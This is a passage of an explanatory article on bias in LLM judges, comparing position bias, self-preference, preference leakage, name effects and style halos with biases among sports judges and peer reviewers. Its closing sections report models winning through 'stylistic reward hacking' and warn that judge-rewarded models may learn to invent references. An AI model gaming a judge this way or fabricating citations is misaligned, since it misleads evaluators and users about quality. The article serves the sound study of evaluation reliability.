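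Norman and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on that measure. When Qwen 3 8B repeated its judgments, its reliability was 0.992, yet swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12%. With so little random variation, the reversals must come mostly from the order. Reversals were more common on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers, where Qwen 3 8B reversed 37% of its verdicts. But Claude Opus 4.6 reversed only 4% on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

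### Drawing lots or judging both orders

A random draw gives contestants an equal chance of a good slot, but as Bruine de Bruin notes, it doesn't reduce the order effect. Contestants who draw the first day are still at a disadvantage. Judging each pair in both orders gives each side the good slot once and removes most of the bias.

Suppose one answer is slightly better than another, by 0.2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning, where 0 means an even chance). An unbiased judge would prefer it 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 55.0% of the time. Suppose a biased judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first.

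| Position of the better answer | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 66.8% |
| Second | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 42.6% |
| Average of both orders | | 54.7% |

The order changes which answer is likely to win, but the better answer's average win rate over both orders is only 0.3 points below the true 55.0%. The same first-position bonus matters less when the answers differ more in quality. With an advantage of 2.0, the better answer wins 92.4% of the time in first position and 81.8% in second, so it is the favourite in either order.

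A strong bias pulls the average towards 50%, so the average isn't exactly right. With a bonus of 2.0 instead of 0.5, the slightly better answer would average only 52.1%. Position bias that remains after swapping therefore makes models look more alike, but under these assumptions it can't put the worse one ahead.

Statisticians can avoid this distortion by including presentation order in the Bradley-Terry model, as *DIAL* (2026) does for model judges. The model then estimates the quality gap and the position bonus separately. In the example, the log-odds in the two orders are 0.7 and −0.3. Their average, 0.2, is the true quality gap, and half their difference, 0.5, is the position bonus.

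Randomising the order works much better for a benchmark than for a music contest, because a pianist gets one random position and a model gets a new one for each question. AlpacaEval randomises the order on 805 questions. Even if every comparison were as close and as biased as in the first example, the random order would typically move the win rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. Arena-Hard-Auto has each pair of answers judged in both orders, which removes even this small effect. Position bias is therefore a poor explanation for a large win on either benchmark.

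### When a disagreement counts as a tie

When judging both orders produces different verdicts, a common rule is to call the comparison a tie. If the two verdicts in the first example are independent, the better answer wins both 28.4% of the time, the worse one wins both 19.1% of the time, and the remaining 52.5% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 54.7% again, the same as averaging the two orders. Excluding ties gives 28.4/(28.4 + 19.1), or 59.9%, which overstates the better answer's lead.

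The rule works less well when every comparison has a correct answer, because a tie then always counts as an error. Soumik found that it lowered the accuracy of all five judges on LLMBar, the set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. On MT-Bench, where people called about a quarter of the comparisons ties, the rule slightly raised every judge's agreement with the human raters.

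## Do judges favour their own side?

Judging both orders doesn't correct a judge's bias towards compatriots, because the judge favours the same side in either position. High marks for compatriots don't by themselves prove favouritism. If Norwegians jump well, Norwegian judges should give many of them high marks.

Researchers get round this by comparing marks for the same performance. All the judges see the same jump, so its true quality drops out when one judge's mark is subtracted from another's:

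excess = (this judge's mark) − (average of the other judges' marks).

Suppose a Polish judge gives a Polish ski jumper 18.5 for style, and the other four judges give 18, 18, 18 and 18.5. The others average 18.125, so the Polish judge's score is 0.375 higher. But some judges are generous to everybody, and if this judge also scores foreign jumpers 0.125 above the other judges on average, only the remaining 0.25 counts as national favour. In a review of the field, *National bias in international sports judging*, Braeunig (2025) warns that ignoring a judge's general leniency can seriously distort the estimate.

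### Ski jumping and figure skating

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges favoured compatriots in both sports. In figure skating, they marked compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher, measured against the spread of different judges' marks for the same performance. A bias of that size can be detected in as few as 20 to 25 performances.

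Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that when a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges slightly lowered their marks for that jumper, which cancelled the advantage. In figure skating, the other judges raised theirs. Zitzewitz reads this as evidence of vote trading, in which judges support each other's skaters. At the 2002 Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a Russian vote for French ice dancers, though she later withdrew the statement.

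Vote trading also makes the same-performance comparison understate a skater's advantage from having a compatriot on the panel. Zitzewitz's estimates imply that, on a panel of eight, the compatriot judge added about three units to the skater's mark for every unit added by each of the other seven judges. Of those ten units, 70% came from the other judges. The comparison would show an excess of only 3 − 1 = 2 units, which would raise the panel's average by 2/8 = 0.25. The actual rise was 10/8 = 1.25, five times as much. Researchers can measure the full advantage only by comparing the same skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel.

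Zitzewitz links the difference between the sports to who appoints the judges. The international ski federation chose the Olympic ski jumping judges and tended to pick the least biased, while national federations chose the skating judges and tended to pick the most biased. A ski jumping judge who wanted to go to the Olympics therefore had a reason to be fair at smaller events, whereas a skating judge had a reason to be biased.

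Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, studied ski jumping in the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons. They had 76,775 marks from 203 competitions, or about 15,000 jumps with five marks each, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than their colleagues did, which is large compared with the typical spread of 0.3 points between judges of the same jump. Of the 12 countries with the most data, only Norway and Finland had judges who did not favour compatriots. The bias was stronger among judges from more corrupt countries.

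Unlike Zitzewitz, Krumer and colleagues found no sign that the other judges compensated. The effect on results is still limited, because a jump's style score is the sum of the three middle marks, so an extra 0.22 on one mark can add at most 0.22 to the total. An addition that small matters only in very close contests, such as the 2020 ski flying world championship, which Norway's Halvor Egner Granerud lost by half a point.

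### Hiding who gave which mark

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which mark, arguing that secrecy would let judges break a vote-trading deal without being caught. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, compared skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, which is possible even when the marks are anonymous. The advantage of having a compatriot grew by about 20% after the change.

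The increase was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that secrecy made things worse. But there was no sign that the reform worked, even though the average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted any one judge's influence.

After a later change to the scoring system, part of a skater's score came from a fixed table of difficulty values. Having a compatriot on the panel raised the marks that depended on judges' opinions but not the difficulty values. If skaters had performed better at those events, one might expect both to rise.

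Officials who can see the individual marks may still miss the most biased judges. The International Skating Union suspended two Chinese judges after the 2018 Olympics. In *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, Dumoulin and Mercier confirmed that both were biased but found other judges who were worse.

### Eight models rank one another

The same-performance comparison works for model judges too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Two models came from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, in random order and with no names shown. The measure of self-preference is

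(average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer).

First place is rank 1, so a positive result means the model placed its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models did so, by an average of 1.22 places. The first two columns below follow from the study's published averages.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven | Average rank from itself | Self-preference |
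|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Simply counting wins would give very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also rated it the best model. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, yet still placed it slightly higher than the other judges did. The measured bias for Opus 5 may be too low, however, because the other judges already gave it an average rank of about two. It could gain at most about one place by favouring itself, and it gained nearly that much.

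The judges also scored each answer out of 5, but these scores depend on how lenient each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them near the top, so it probably scored every answer harshly. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge has to fill the same eight places.

None of this shows that the models misjudged their own answers, because doctors have not finished reviewing them. A model could also appear to favour itself while applying one standard to every answer, because it uses much the same standard to write answers as to judge them. If that standard treats short answers with firm recommendations as what doctors want, the model will write them that way and then rank them highly. This problem hardly arises in sport, since a ski judge has no part in the jump.

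Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, reported a much larger effect on a simpler task. Four models judged 8,000 pairs of definitions, some from five established English dictionaries and some written by the models themselves. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for one model. The four judges agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.357), so their collective judgement is a rather weak standard for deciding how much of that preference was unearned.

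### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to test judges only on pairs of equally good answers, where a fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

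The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the model chose a pre-selected answer both times when comparing two equally good answers by other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

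Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences for style or length, contrary to the paper's claim. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the pre-selected one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, and subtracting it corrects for indecision. A judge that favours bullet points and uses them in its own answers would still get a high bias score.

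Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, either, because the correlation between the two scoring models was only 0.66. When a strong model and a weak one get the same score from such noisy marking, the strong model's answer is probably better. That would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak ones look biased against themselves. It may explain some of the small models' negative scores, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

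### Do models prefer themselves because they are right?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own response. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, factual and programming questions, using pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Most of the self-preference in strong models was therefore justified.

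The results differ for problems the judge itself got wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often. Judges did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer as self-preference. They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', and it accounted for 89.6% of the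 measured self-preference on average. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

More of the bias remained for some models on AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, where three other models voted on which answer was worse. When its own answer was the worse one, Gemma 2 9B gave it an average 43.5% chance of being better, 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 39.1% and 6.8 points.

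Roytburg and colleagues' control establishes whether a judge favours its own text, but that isn't enough to make a benchmark fair. If a judge makes a certain mistake and accepts it from any model that makes the same one, the control would find no self-preference, yet the judge and the models that share its mistake would still get credit for wrong answers.

### Models that learned from the judge

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may recognise its own habits in the new model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on 30,000 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then each judged the two trained models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

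The leakage score is another form of the same-performance comparison. It measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50 = 24%. The actual score averaged 23.6% across both students and both benchmarks.

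Preference tuning produced a much smaller effect. When the teachers only chose the better of two answers for DPO training, the score was 5.2%. This is reassuring for studies that use a model's labels but not its prose, although the result comes from one small model and one pair of teachers.

When asked directly, the teachers recognised their students' answers with accuracy close to chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time, so the students had inherited something distinctive. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

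The effect on a real leaderboard looks modest. AlpacaEval 2 ranked its own judge, a GPT-4 preview model, one place higher than human voters on Chatbot Arena did. It ranked three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as student models of GPT-4, an average of 1.33 places higher. With so few models, these differences could easily have other causes.

### When the other judges share the bias

For the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero (−0.1%). The two judges may have been fair, or they may have favoured the same features in the students' answers. The score would be near zero either way, because subtracting one judge's verdict from the other's removes any bias they share.

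This weakness is serious for model judges, because they learn from much of the same text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour answers they find predictable (those with low perplexity), whether or not they wrote them. Judges with similar training will often find the same text predictable. Suppose every model judge gives a typical chatbot answer one undeserved point, and the model that wrote it adds another half. The comparison would show a bias of 0.5, but the model would have marked its own answer 1.5 points higher than an equally good answer by a human.

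Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that this happens within model families. The seven other judges in their comparison include the author's sibling, the second model from the same family. They also report that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Let *x* be the favour an answer gets from its author, compared with the six unrelated judges, and *y* the favour it gets from the sibling. The two published averages then give

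x − y/7 = 1.22 and (x + y)/2 = 1.27,

so *x* is about 1.4 places and *y* about 1.2. If both averages weight the judgments equally, the models favoured their siblings' answers almost as much as their own. Li and colleagues found that the family effect was weaker across generations. The leakage score was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the teachers and 2.8% when they were older members of the same families.

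The arithmetic resembles that of vote trading in figure skating, where most of a skater's advantage came from judges of other nationalities. The cause must be different, though, because model judges that work in separate sessions can't see each other's marks or return a favour at a later event, so they have no obvious way to make a deal. Shared taste is enough to make them vote as a bloc. Because they can't see each other's marks, they also can't offset another judge's bias, as the ski jumping judges in Zitzewitz's study did.

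An outside standard can reveal a bias that all the judges share. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human reference scores to estimate how much a judge overrates its own answers and those of its model family, then subtracts that amount. The correction is only as good as the human scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) instead records how predictable each answer is to the judge and checks whether the judge's preference for its own family changes after accounting for predictability.

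### Keeping relatives off the panel

The obvious remedy is to stop models from judging their own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' full results, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answer puts Sonnet 5 ahead, with 4.5 against Sol's 4.7, and doesn't change the rest of the order.

Leaving out those ranks removes only part of the bias. When Sol moved its own answer up three places, it pushed three rivals' answers down one place each, and those lower ranks still count. Braeunig's review calls the human equivalent competitor bias, in which judges mark down their compatriots' rivals. Organisers could avoid this by removing a judge's own answer before the judge ranks the rest. Siblings showed nearly as much favour, so answers from the judge's whole family should probably be removed too.

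If relatives are excluded, different models face different judges, and some judges may be harsher than others. But using the same judges for everybody can also be unfair. Suppose judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take turns, as they do at Artificial Analysis, with no exception for relatives. A Claude model would then have a judge from its own family for about a third of its comparisons, while a Meta model would never have one.

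A rule based on company names also misses models that learned from another company's answers, and most developers don't disclose their training data. Researchers can at least report results separately for each judge, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a team can choose its own judge as freely as a national skating federation can. OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, and the two judges that favoured themselves most in Ansari and colleagues' study were both OpenAI models.

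## Do judges mark the name rather than the work?

A judge with no compatriot in the contest can still favour a competitor with a famous name. Reputation is hard to separate from quality because most famous competitors became famous by being good. To isolate the effect of reputation, researchers need judges to mark the same performance or text with and without the name.

### Skaters the judges already knew

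*The name game*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, tested whether figure skating judges favour skaters they know. Judges marked the short programmes of 14 female skaters, whom some judges knew and others did not. On average, the skaters placed higher with the judges who knew them. These judges gave higher marks for technical merit and artistic impression. Their deductions for errors did not differ significantly from the other judges', and they were no better or worse at identifying the elements of the routine. They seem to have noticed the same mistakes but still thought better of the performance as a whole.

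According to *The Issue of Unconscious Bias in Referee Decisions*, Findlay and Ste-Marie reported the same pattern among Canadian skaters. The paper also cites evidence that baseball umpires favour high-status players. But researchers can't assign reputations at random, so the judges who knew the skaters may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

A reputation can also form during the event. In a two-stage skating contest, the running order of the second stage gives judges a hint of how each skater did in the first. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* used a regression discontinuity design, comparing competitors just on either side of a cut-off, and found that judges relied on the earlier scores even though they were explicitly instructed not to.

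### The laureate and the research associate

Scientific journals and conferences can control what a reviewer knows. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference with 500 submissions. Most papers had four reviewers. Two could see the authors' names and affiliations, and the other two could not.

Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. These multipliers would raise a 30% chance of a positive review to 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Reviewers who saw the names gave about the same average score as those who didn't, so the names seem to have helped some papers at the expense of others.

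Part of this effect may come from real differences in quality. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to adjust for quality, but two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If papers from top companies really are better, such noisy scores capture only some of the difference, and the rest looks like favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how this kind of noise affects the test. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw the names favoured papers from top institutions.

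Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *Nobel and novice* by sending out a single finance paper for review. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a research associate with 42 citations. In the main comparison, reviewers saw no author's name until they had agreed to review the paper. They then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

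| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The reviewers who saw Smith's name gave better answers to all six of the journal's standard questions. A reviewer might reasonably trust a laureate's reasoning more, but one of the questions was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, and those were identical in every version. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the marks for separate criteria.

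The experiment used only one paper and one very famous name, and other studies have found smaller effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak evidence that reviewers favor authors from particular countries or institutions. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to blind or open review. Authors from the top institutions did about equally well under both systems, while those from mid-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

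### Hiding the name

The usual remedy is blinding, which means removing the name before the judge sees the work. Wine competitions can do this by serving the wine in plain glasses, and the conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied adopted it for all papers from 2018. Skating competitions can't blind their judges, who have to watch the skater.

Blinding mainly removes the famous author's advantage. Huber and colleagues found that reviewers who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. When this effect was included, the version with Inoua's name no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous one, but the version with the name of Smith, the famous author, still did much better.

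Blinding can also fail to conceal who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote blinded papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end blind review, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain.

### The same text under another label

Research on human panels predicts that a model judge will score a text higher under a prestigious name. Several experiments with model reviewers confirm this. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) attached famous authors' names or invented CVs to abstracts and found that the scores shifted systematically. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) changed the authors' details and found a strong bias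 towards highly ranked institutions.

In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a model reviewing the same manuscripts recommended rejection about 25% less often when it was shown the authors' identities. Papers from low-prestige institutions got nearly the same quality scores as the others but more rejections. Similarly, the skating judges made the same deductions for errors but gave different overall marks.

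Labels on ordinary text have smaller average effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current models to give the writing in four unpublished documents a score out of 10. Only the filename changed, attributing the text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, "Sergey", "Chen" or nobody. Each model scored every combination 152 times. The labels typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the gap between two labels reached 0.85 points on a book excerpt.

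Effects on individual documents partly cancel out in these averages. Gemini 4 Argon scored documents by "Chen" only 0.05 points lower than those by "Sergey" overall, but it scored the book excerpt 0.35 points lower and an exam answer 0.24 points higher. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would average out much of this variation, but not a preference that recurs in every document. In Popov's second study, for example, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a human's.

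How the judge receives the text can matter more than the label. Claude Sonnet gave the unlabelled exam answer an average of 3.56 when Popov sent it through one service and 5.57 through another. Adding Claude's name raised the score by 0.69 points on the first service and 0.01 on the second. When Popov uploaded the answer as a file, the name lowered the score by 0.28.

A judge's written reasons don't reliably show whether a label affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges trusted experts most, then other humans, then language models, and unknown sources least, but rarely mentioned the source when explaining a verdict.

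### Invented references

An answer can also seem more authoritative because it cites a source. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how six model judges from 2024 responded to real model names and to invented references. They also repeated the comparisons unchanged, which shows how many verdicts change without these cues.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat | With model names shown | With an invented reference |
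|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 13.8% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 14.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 13.2% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |

Adding names raised the judges' inconsistency by at most six percentage points above its ordinary level, and didn't raise it at all for GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind AlpacaEval 2's judge. References had a larger effect on most judges. The comparison is approximate, because the reference test used fewer questions, and the figures count changes in either direction. Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did.

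Ye and colleagues suggest telling the judge to disregard identity. The skating judges Courty studied had a similar instruction and didn't follow it, so removing the name is safer. But organisers can't simply remove references, because a real one may make an answer better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature, such as a reference. The training reduced the biases they tested and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

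### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Most benchmarks hide the model's name from the judge, but not its writing style. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a model with a very distinctive style might both recognise its own text easily and rate it highly.

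In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 sentences, and the same ten models then scored all the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

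With no labels, the judges scored their own selections only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for selection quality and judge severity. That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same marks. An analysis that kept all ten also found no significant preference overall, though individual judges varied a lot.

Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, and who had really made the selection didn't matter. All ten judges showed this preference. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility.

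A model that believes a text is its own will therefore usually score it higher. Chae and colleagues also take the unlabelled result as evidence against the theory that judges favour text they find predictable. That goes too far, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences, which removed any familiar wording along with the clues a judge might use to recognise its own writing.

In Popov's second study, three models wrote 90 texts, and judges from the same three families scored them under different filenames with the wording unchanged. To estimate self-preference without a label, Popov predicted each judge's score for its own family's text from the judge's general severity and the other judges' scores for that family. The first column shows how far the actual score exceeded the prediction. The second shows how much higher the judge scored its family's text under the family's own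 name than under a rival's.

| Judge | Preference for its own family's text, with no label | Effect of the family's own name instead of a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

If GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for these texts depended on attributing them to its own model family, a rival's name should have weakened it. The name made almost no difference, which suggests that the preference came from the writing itself. Gemini 4 Argon responded more to the name, but the effect was still much smaller than its preference when no name was given. However, the judges may have ignored a false filename, and "ChatGPT" is a weaker cue than "your own selection".

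Li and colleagues' teacher models likewise favoured their students' answers while barely recognising them. A judge doesn't need to recognise a text to prefer it, so we shouldn't expect hiding the name to remove self-preference.

### Which wins this puts in doubt

A famous name is a poor explanation for a model's wins on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard-Auto or MT-Bench. In a typical preference-tuning study, the models before and after tuning come from the same family, so even if the judge saw their names, the names would help both about equally.

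A win is more doubtful if tuning made the model write more like its judge. The preferences of 0.34 and 0.55 points in Popov's study are larger than the 0.3 points that separated DPO from Qu and colleagues' variant on MT-Bench, although the tasks were different. If the gain disappears under a judge from an unrelated family, shared style is one likely reason.

When the winning answers to medical, legal or research questions cite more sources than the losing ones, the wins need a different check. A judge that can't look up references may reward invented ones, and a model trained with that judge's verdicts as rewards may learn to invent more references.

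Some evaluations aren't fully blind. In self-refinement, a model scores and revises its own drafts, and telling it that the drafts are its own can trigger the bias that Chae and colleagues measured. In tests like GDPval-AA, where models submit files, a filename or hidden data can reveal the author even when the organisers withhold the name. Popov recommends scrambling such data before judging, which is much easier than disguising a style.

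## Do judges reward length and polish over substance?

A judge can favour a style without knowing whose it is. Human raters also make a related error called the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every separate mark. In the finance-paper experiment, seeing the Nobel laureate's name improved reviewers' answers to all six of the journal's questions, even the one about the figures and tables, which were unchanged.

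Marks alone rarely prove a halo effect, because a good performer is often good at several things. A skier who attempts the hardest tricks probably also lands them well, so marks for difficulty and execution will rise together even if the judge scores both fairly. The finance experiment avoids this problem because the paper stayed the same.

If model judges behave like human raters, their scores for accuracy, completeness and style should be more correlated than the answers justify. Research on panels doesn't predict which quality will influence the scores most. It also offers little evidence about length, because contests usually fix how much each competitor presents. For example, every taster gets a glass, and every halfpipe skier goes down the same channel. A language model, however, can triple the length of its answers if training rewards it.

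### Five marks and a verdict

Feuer and colleagues changed the instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto so that the judge compared answers on five criteria as well as overall. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different fine-tuning, but they ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave these average correlations:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
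|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give heavy weight to style and completeness and almost none to conciseness, but the correlations support a weaker claim. For all four judges, ranking the models by style gave exactly the same order as ranking them overall. Such a perfect match would be practically impossible across hundreds of single verdicts, so the correlations must be between the models' total scores. GPT-4 would beat OPT-125M on almost any criterion, so with models this different, most correlations would be high whatever weights the judges used. The correlations also can't show whether good style raised the overall verdict or a good overall impression raised the mark for style. The correlation for conciseness is better evidence of how judges weigh it, although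 it may partly reflect that the better models wrote longer answers.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and criteria with four judges, two of them open reasoning models. The judges were told not to mix criteria, for example to ignore how complete an answer was when marking its correctness. The scores for most pairs of criteria still had correlations above 0.93.

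The same work tested whether the overall verdict follows from the five marks by fitting it as a weighted sum of them, with and without interaction terms. The best fit left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it left 71% unexplained with reasoning on and 87% to 90% with it off, though this judge failed to return usable marks in 13% to 17% of comparisons. After the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into ratings, the five criteria explained nearly all of the variation.

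Feuer and Tseng's team argue that the conversion hides the judges' incoherence. Averaging should produce some of this effect, since random departures from the criteria largely cancel out over 500 questions. A near-perfect fit is also easy to get with about a dozen models and five correlated marks. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for polish, so a stable ranking isn't evidence that the judge applied the criteria.

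### One wrong fact or a sarcastic tone

Altering the answers is a better test, because the researchers know what they changed. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the top-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that had ranked above GPT-4, and made four altered sets. For one set, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand, such as saying that a condition never holds when the original said it always does. For the other three, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers and told it not to change the factual claims. It made one set as repetitive as possible, shortened another as much as it could, and gave the last an obnoxious tone. To save money, they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

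| Alteration | Share of the score lost | What a score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland and repetitive | 8% | 36.8 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| Compressed | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 1.6 |

The alterations aren't equally large. The factual error changes one claim, while the sarcastic tone runs through the whole answer. People would also mark down a rude answer, and they might find a fully compressed one hard to follow. But the judge penalised the compressed answer far more heavily than the one with a key fact reversed, even though acting on the wrong advice would leave a reader worse off than getting the right advice in few words.

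The small loss for bland, repetitive text suggests the judge gave little weight to elegant prose. It rewarded full answers and a polite tone. Feuer and colleagues describe the winning model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call this "stylistic reward hacking".

GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the wrong facts. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from a judgment bias, where its verdict depends on features that don't matter for the task. Both let a polished wrong answer win on a leaderboard, but a more knowledgeable judge should make fewer errors, while it could still have the same biases.

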